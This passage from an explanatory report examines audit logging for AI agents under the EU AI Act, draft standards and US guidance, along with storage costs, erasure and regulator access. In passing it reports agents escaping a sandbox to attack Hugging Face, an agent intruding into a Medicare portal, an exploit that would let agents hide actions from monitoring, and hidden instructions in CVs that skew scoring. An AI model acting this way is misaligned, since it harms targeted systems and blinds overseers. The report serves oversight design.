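Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose. The annotated copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Whether the system is an agent does not affect its classification. The agents discussed so far would probably be classified as follows.

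| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent that answers refund questions | No | Annex III does not list customer service |
| Gym-booking assistant | No | Annex III does not list leisure bookings |
| Coding agent in ordinary software work | No | Annex III does not list programming |
| Agent that sifts CVs or manages staff performance | Yes | Annex III lists employment |
| Agent that answers a technician's questions about a medical device | Usually not | User assistance alone is not a safety function |

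An agent can cause serious harm without falling under Article 12. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which is not an Annex III use.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document its reasons before it supplies the system, and authorities can ask to see them. Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not by itself exempt a system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification.

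That view comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high-risk guidelines*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, but according to the newsletter they will probably influence how national authorities apply the law.

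Under the draft, splitting a task among several agents does not avoid the rules. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, reads the draft as treating a coordinating agent and its sub-agents as one high-risk system if together they work towards a high-risk decision. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, a second scores them and a third writes to the applicants. The provider would need logs that trace each application through all three agents. If the agents come from different vendors, the provider would also have to deal with mismatched log formats and missing shared identifiers.

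### The two logging standards

Article 12 does not define "event". Two standards are meant to help providers decide what to record. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical standard, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects the technical requirements with the Act.

The European standard is the one meant to have legal effect. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider may use another method, but it has to show that its logs satisfy Article 12.

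ISO/IEC 24970 contains requirements and an information model, which is a sample structure for log data. The abstract from StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as designed for use with a risk management system. This means that a provider first identifies what could go wrong and then chooses events that would reveal it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists three kinds of trigger for a log entry in the 2025 draft. Applied to the email agent, they would produce entries like these:

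| Trigger | Entry in the email run |
|---|---|
| Routine operation | The database query and the delivery of the email |
| Automated monitoring | The block on text A, which contained an account number |
| Human oversight | Omar's approval of text B |

The draft also asks for details of errors, including the failed operation, retries, fallbacks and any escalation to a person. Entries have timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These details would cover much of a sufficient record, but whether the log links text A to text B depends on how the provider classifies the block. If the block counts as a failed operation, the second attempt is a retry and the log should connect the two. But the block was also a check that worked correctly, and if the provider classifies it that way, the log may contain two emails with no recorded connection.

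According to VDE, prEN 18229-1 distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. An agent's memory would presumably count as internal data, and a web page it reads as part of its environment. The draft also covers what instructions for use must contain, so it should affect what deployers know to look for.

Neither standard will make logs from different providers interchangeable. VDE notes that ISO/IEC 24970 imposes no fixed schema, so two providers could both comply and still name every field differently. They would still need a shared format, such as OpenTelemetry's.

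Both standards were unfinished in June 2026. National bodies voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover page of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith reports that by June ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still marks the European version as a final draft. The requirements described above come from the 2025 draft, so providers should check them against the published text. Sharif's claim that the Agent Audit Trail matches both standards also refers to drafts.

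### US rules and agency guidance

Memorandum M-26-14, from the Office of Management and Budget, applies to US federal agencies but not to private companies. It covers security logs in general and is relevant to AI agents mainly because their activity passes through the systems that agencies monitor.

John Harmon of Elastic writes in FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era* that the memorandum organises logging around two purposes. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means collecting and analysing security events as they occur to catch unusual activity early. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, which follow when something looks suspicious. Agencies must keep their logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year.

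The previous memorandum, M-21-31, set retention periods for a long list of log types. According to Harmon, agencies found it impractical and expensive to store so much. The new memorandum shortens the minimum retention period and says agencies should set priorities by risk. They can leave logs where they are, as long as analysts can search them from one place. Elastic sells search software, so Harmon has a commercial interest in stressing searchability, but an analyst with minutes to decide does need to search logs quickly.

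The six-month requirements in M-26-14 and the AI Act differ. The Act requires companies to keep logs but does not set a search speed, so a recruitment company could comply with archived files that take a week to restore. M-26-14 would not allow a federal agency to store its first six months of logs that way.

Requiring fewer log types gives agencies more freedom but also makes it easier to leave out a field. An agency that ranks its logs by risk may decide that an office agent's tool calls are unimportant and discover only after an incident that they mattered. Harmon advises agencies to keep what they built under the old rules while they wait for an official logging architecture.

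Official guidance written specifically for agents is advisory. Six national cyber security agencies published the Five Eyes guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026. Zuplo, which sells gateways for agents, quotes the agencies' warning that a confused deputy can leave "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". As a remedy, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and replacing long-lived credentials.

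In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, with a concept paper on applying existing identity standards. The project could eventually help auditors establish who asked for an action, the hardest item in an audit, but the concept paper does not require anyone to record it. NIST's separate report on monitoring deployed AI is also advisory.

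Zuplo finds four shared expectations in guidance of this kind: minimal privileges, a verified identity for each agent, a way to stop it immediately, and an audit trail that shows which agent did what, when and for whom. Customers and auditors may demand these before any law does. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, already gives auditors a framework for doing so. But Zuplo cites a survey by another vendor, Kiteworks, in which 60% of respondents could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. A deployer that cannot do this would have trouble meeting the AI Act's requirement to suspend a risky system.

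### An office agent that starts sorting CVs

The rules are hardest to apply when nobody decides to build a high-risk system. Suppose a company buys a general office agent, and its use changes during 2028 (details invented for illustration):

| Month | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| January | Drafts emails and summarises meetings |
| March | Summarises CVs for Lena, who runs recruitment |
| April | Ranks candidates by criteria that Lena has asked it to remember |
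| June | Ranks every new application overnight and drafts rejections, which Lena approves in batches |

By April, the agent is sifting CVs, which is a high-risk use even with Lena's approval. Its work in March is harder to classify. Summarizing might qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption if it poses no significant risk to applicants, but a summary that leaves out a candidate's main qualification could keep that person from getting the job.

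DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that users determine what a multi-purpose tool does, so a user that puts one to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. Data Protection Report's guide gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. On this reading, Lena's employer became a provider in April, probably without noticing, and should have built the log.

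Under the draft guidelines, an agent's intended purpose also includes high-risk uses if the vendor described it as suitable for almost any task and did not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. DLA Piper points out that excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. If the intended purpose includes high-risk uses, the vendor would have needed logging that meets Article 12 from the start, even for customers that only use the agent to summarise meetings.

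The two answers have very different practical effects because a vendor can add logging to its own harness, while Lena's employer may be unable to, since it cannot change the harness or see everything the agent receives. Under the draft, a vendor that wants to avoid these duties has to restrict the product clearly and consistently, which would make it harder to sell as a general-purpose assistant.

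The exemption for older systems adds another uncertainty. If the vendor first sold the agent in 2026, it may argue that the product is exempt until its design changes significantly. Lena's employer has a weaker argument, because it first used the agent to sort applicants in 2028. The amendment does not directly address a product that was on the market before the deadline but became high-risk afterwards.

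A gap in the law also makes the change difficult to detect. Under Article 12, logs must help to identify a substantial modification, which includes a change to the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The change in April would qualify, but the requirement applies only to systems that are already high-risk. If the agent was an ordinary office tool until then, nobody had to keep the records that would show the change.

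An ordinary log might not show when the agent began sorting applicants, because reading a file and drafting an email look the same whether the file contains minutes or a CV. To establish the date, an investigator would need Lena's requests, the file names, the memory entry with her criteria, and a record of who created the overnight job. If the company started keeping these only in June, it could not show how the agent had ranked candidates in April and May.

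The operator can reduce this risk without recording everything. It could block the agent's access to the recruitment folder until someone approves it, or send an alert when the agent first opens the folder. It could also require approval for new scheduled jobs. These controls wouldn't catch a CV that Lena pastes into a chat, but they would probably have stopped the overnight ranking.

### Events, but not replays

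Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events and allow a level of traceability suited to its purpose, but it does not require that a run can be replayed. VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970 describes logs that support audits and diagnosis, but no replay function. M-26-14 comes closer, because Harmon describes investigators reconstructing activity across accounts, computers and networks, although they do this by joining log entries rather than running the software again.

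A company's records could therefore comply without supporting playback. A recruitment agent's log might show that the agent read a CV, produced a score and drafted a rejection, but omit the model's full output and the text it received. Whether that log satisfies Article 12 depends on the risk. If the provider knows that hidden instructions in a CV can manipulate the score, the first purpose gives it a reason to keep the text, because the manipulation would be hard to identify without it.

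Re-execution depends on whether the old model still exists. The AI Office can demand access to a system it supervises and could use that access to run tests, but the logging articles do not require companies to keep old models for re-execution. Operators of hosted models often couldn't keep them anyway. A duty to keep model outputs and tool results for playback would be more realistic, but in the recruitment case it would mean storing the contents of every applicant's CV a second time.

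## How much to record, who keeps it and who may read it

Where the law leaves open how much to record, some advise operators to record everything, and others advise them to record in proportion to risk. A second copy of every applicant's CV, for example, would help an investigator, but it would also cost money to store and could be stolen.

### The two positions

The case for recording every step of every run has three premises:

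1. Agents fail in ways that nobody predicts, so an operator can't know beforehand which step will matter.
2. If the log omits a field, nobody can recover it later, and a re-execution may take a different path.
3. Keeping the record costs less than lacking it after serious harm.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue for the risk-based approach from different premises:

1. Recording every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents costs too much. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks.
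2. Reviewers already receive more alerts than they can handle and miss important ones.
3. Operators can tell which deployments carry the most risk.

They conclude that companies should leave some reasoning steps and tool calls out of their logs, and monitor heavily only where the stakes are high. They write that companies currently base this choice more on engineering budgets than on risk.

Their second premise counts against raising more alerts but not against storing more records, because a record that nobody opens adds nothing to an analyst's queue. An operator can therefore store every record and still raise few alerts.

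The third premise is only partly right. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, and the gym assistant was booking classes, so a risk ranking might have put both near the bottom. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves defend monitoring because nobody can predict every failure. But ranking deployments takes less foresight than predicting failures, because the operator only needs to know what an agent can reach and how freely it acts. An earlier Partnership on AI report by Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues offers one way to rank them, separating agents that follow predefined workflows from those that choose and chain their own tools and remember things between sessions. A UC Berkeley framework grades autonomy from 0 to 5 and calls for comprehensive activity logging at levels 4 and 5, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten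 to outrun oversight*. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded assurance, like that in aviation, for agents in settings such as power grids.

The top tier is also growing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

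The premise about missing fields is sound, but it shows only that every record needs certain fields, such as the approver's identity, not that an operator must keep the full text of every run for years.

### What a sample keeps

Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where teams coped with the volume of traffic by logging only a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for common events. If a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, a 1% sample contains about 3,000 runs after a month, enough to estimate the rate of a fault that affects 2% of runs. But if a single run breaks into a government portal, there is only a 1% chance that the sample includes it.

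Sampling works better when an incident involves many runs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, so a 1% sample would almost certainly have kept at least one of their transcripts, and about seven on average. Those would have shown that an attack took place, but not much about how the agents organised it. Even METR's first set of transcripts, which was far larger, did not include the agents that wrote most of the messages METR looked up.

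*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses a sampling method by weighing the savings against the lost detail. One of its errors was to start by testing an invalid sampling rate of 0. The methods aim to keep a representative subset of traces, so they may discard the atypical ones that an auditor usually needs.

An operator can do better by keeping every run in full for, say, 14 days and then deciding what to retain. By then it knows whether a filter blocked a call, a person overrode the agent or a customer complained. It can keep those runs plus a random sample of the rest. If its rules select the harmful run with probability f and the random sample keeps a share s of the rest, the chance that the record survives is

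f + (1 − f)s

With f = 0.6 and s = 0.01, this is about 60%. But f is low for harm that nobody has recognised yet. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion up to 54 days after it happened. If full records were kept for only 14 days, this one would have been gone by early July unless a rule had happened to select it.

OpenAI could find the run because it had kept its records. Its review of agents' tests goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Old records also let a company test new detectors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.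 These are good reasons for a company that trains new models to keep records for a long time, though a gym with one booking assistant has less to gain.

### Storage for 10,000 runs a day

Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured what agents leave on disk. One working system, which prepares supply-chain quotes, had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. The estimate below uses that average and these assumptions:

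- The company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, each leaving 56 MB.
- The company keeps records for 183 days.
- A run has 50 actions, and a short record of each takes 512 bytes. That is the storage per event added by the recorder that Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built for agents.
- Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month.

| Policy | Stored after 183 days | Monthly cost by then | Record of one unnoticed incident after 54 days |
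|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as the software saves it | 102 TB | $2,050 | Complete |
| Everything, with duplicates removed | 3–21 TB | $60–430 | Complete |
| Everything for 14 days, then 6% of runs | 13.5 TB | $270 | Only if a rule or the sample selected it |
| A random 1% of runs | 1 TB | $20 | 1% chance |
| A short record of every action | 0.05 TB | $1 | The actions, but no text |

The average matters for storage budgets because a few runs are huge. Half the tasks in the quoting system produced less than 715 KB, but a tenth produced more than 81 MB. An operator that budgeted from the median would expect about 7 GB a day instead of 560 GB. The table's figures come from one system, and agents that handle video, for example, could need far more storage.

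Much of the volume is repetition. Some frameworks save the entire history after every step. If each of 200 steps adds 2 KB, the final history is 400 KB, but the saved copies add up to

2 KB × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) ≈ 40 MB

When Yu and colleagues had an agent reread a 2 KB file 200 times, the LangGraph framework stored 323 MB of data. They then cut storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 across seven frameworks by keeping one copy of each repeated block and replacing the others with references. The restored files still supported the same reconstruction of past conversations. The second row of the table assumes that the quoting system's storage would shrink by similar factors.

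Storage costs alone therefore don't make full recording impractical for this company. Reviewing the records costs much more than storing them. OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Storing that much at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $33,000 a day. Srikumar and Nguyen's objection therefore applies more strongly to processing records than to keeping them, and an operator can put off most of the processing until it has a reason to examine them.

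The short record costs little to store, so an operator can keep one for agents in every tier and retain full text for long periods only for agents that can do serious harm. An auditor could then establish months later that an agent had sent an email and who had approved it, even if the email's text had been deleted.

### Personal data in a log that resists deletion

The stronger objection to keeping everything is that prompts, tool results and memories contain a lot of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and, in many cases, to erase it when the person asks. Logging counts as data processing under the GDPR. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes companies that keep every log in case they need it to prove compliance. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded one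 company for storing too much information in its logs of erasure requests.

Suppose customer 4471 asks the company to erase their data. Their name and account number are in the customer database, in the context of every model call that followed the query, perhaps in a memory note, and in the mail server's records. If a hash chain protects the log, erasing a record breaks the chain, just as deleting one to hide a mistaken refund would.

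#### Redaction

Software can mask names and numbers before it writes the log, so nobody can steal them from it, but auditors can't read them there either. If an account number appears only as "[number]", an auditor can't tell whose number the agent leaked. Replacing each value with a consistent pseudonym lets the auditor see where the same value recurs, although the data remains personal for anyone who can reverse the replacement. Masking software also misses identifying details in free text, such as "the dentist in our village".

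Employees appear in these logs too. Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or a role for a person who overrides an agent. The company's fourth rule requires Omar and Dana to be different people, which a consistent pseudonym would show but a role such as "team lead" would not.

#### Encrypted content with deletable keys

Another method encrypts the text and stores it outside the chain. The chain holds a short record with the time, the tool and a hash of the text. The operator erases the text by destroying the key, and the chain still passes its check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a variant that clears the encrypted text after the retention period and logs the clearing as a new entry.

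How the operator creates the keys matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate a key for each batch of events from one master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key:

batch key = KDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = KDF(batch key, event number)

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same key from the same inputs, but nobody can work out the inputs from the key. An auditor who needs three events out of 1,000 receives three keys and can't work out the others. But destroying an event's key doesn't erase the event, because the operator can calculate the key again from the master secret. Erasing events by destroying keys requires independent random keys, so here the operator has to delete the encrypted text itself, including any backups.

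NovaFabric, the recorder with several replay modes, gives each person a separate key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels the feature experimental and says it doesn't cover images, very large files or data captured through some of the software's other routes. If a court case requires the company to preserve one set of records, the current version postpones every erasure until that order ends. An earlier version of the erasure commands reported success without erasing anything.

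Per-person keys also work poorly for records that mention several people. In alert 2207, one tool result contained 212 customers' data, so the harness would have to split the result and encrypt each customer's part separately. The shared blocks that save space cause a similar problem, because the operator can delete a block only when no other record uses it.

#### Hashes in place of text

The Agent Audit Trail draft stores hashes and no raw text. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed limits on agents' actions, does the same for sensitive details of a call, so that the operator can disclose a value later and prove that it matches the hash. Sharif's draft claims that its content hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". That is strictly true, but an attacker can hash guesses until one matches, if there are few enough possibilities. An eight-digit account number has 100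 million possible values, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second would test them all in a tenth of a second. A long email is much harder to guess, unless the attacker knows the template and lacks only the name and amount.

Plain hashes also reveal when two records contain the same text. Where that matters, Yu and colleagues recommend adding a salt, a random value that the software mixes in before hashing. If each record has its own long, secret salt, an outsider can't test guesses about the text, and destroying the salt has much the same effect as destroying a key.

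When someone requests erasure, Sharif's draft replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time and original hash so that software can accept the break in the chain. The tombstone should also keep the hash of the full content, so someone who guesses a short value can still confirm it after the erasure. The draft's instruction elsewhere to look for personal data "even in hashed form" seems to conflict with its claim that a tombstone removes all of it. Tombstones can also hide mistakes, since an employee could erase the record of the $900 refund and give a privacy request as the reason. The auditor would see that a record had been erased and should ask for the request, so the company has to keep the request in some form.

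### Who holds which part

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The request as received, its own hidden instructions, the full reasoning | The effects of tool calls, the operator's approvals |
| Operator | Contexts, tool calls and results, memory, approvals | The full reasoning, what happened inside an outside tool |
| Tool provider | Requests received and changes made in its own system | The task and the agent's reasons |

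Srikumar and Nguyen warn that these parties don't share their data. People outside the arrangement have even less data. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a conference in May, proposes a division of duties. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Under auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The duties fall as follows:

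- The agent's developer builds the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The developer also gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs against changes, and monitors them.
- When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps the trails consistent.

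The document has no legal force. The principle assigns no duty to tool providers and does not specify who counts as an authorised party. The duty to log reasoning may be impossible to meet with a closed model. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

A person who runs an agent on their own computer may be its developer, deployer and overseer at once. *Right to History* (2026) argues that people should be entitled to a tamper-evident record of every agent action on their hardware. Such a record would give them evidence in a dispute with a vendor, but it would not include whatever the provider of a hosted model keeps on its servers.

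If custody is divided and one company publishes only the fingerprint of its log, the other can check the log for changes but can't make the first company produce it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore call for a separate agreement on who stores the encrypted text and when they must disclose it. Companies that pass tasks between their agents should settle this in their contract.

### When a regulator may read the records

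| Access | Main advantage | Trade-secret objection | Surveillance objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | The authority reads only what it has a reason to read | A broad request can expose prompts, tools and clients' business | "All runs in June" includes every customer's conversations |
| Standing | It can find faults before anyone reports harm | Outsiders see unreleased products and may later work for a rival | The state could read people's dealings with agents without suspecting anyone |
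| After an incident | It is limited to one event | Weaker, though records may reveal security flaws | The records still include victims and bystanders |

Access after an incident is the least intrusive option, but it starts only when somebody recognises the incident and reports it. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach about a month after documenting it. Information Age reports that it offered the agency "supporting evidence", so the company under examination would have made the first selection of evidence. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting duty would shorten the delay, but it can't help with an intrusion the company has missed.

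An authority that can request records doesn't have to wait for a report, but it needs to know what to ask for. If the request is narrow, a company can meet it in full and still leave out the runs that matter. The authority can reduce this risk by first asking for the short records of all runs in a period, then choosing which texts to read.

AI companies' voluntary schemes for outside evaluators are further advanced than any example of standing access by a regulator. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Nobody would have known to request records about that flaw. To protect trade secrets, the researchers worked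 on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, and OpenAI could redact their public summary. They could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The terms have since changed somewhat. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Thezvi considers this good work but says it still falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

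Small teams and financial ties also limit standing access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly and already had a business partnership with it. A regulator would avoid that conflict of interest but would raise the surveillance objection, since it could pass what it reads to the police or the tax office.

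A compromise would give a regulator standing access to the short records of the largest developers and operators, but require it to state a reason before reading any text. This wouldn't fully answer the objection, because a list of tools, times and accounts can show that someone consulted a medical agent every night. The protection for the text also depends on which keys the law lets an authority demand. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, an event key opens one event and a batch key opens a whole batch (100 events in their cost estimate). An authority that obtained the master secret could read everything the operator had kept.
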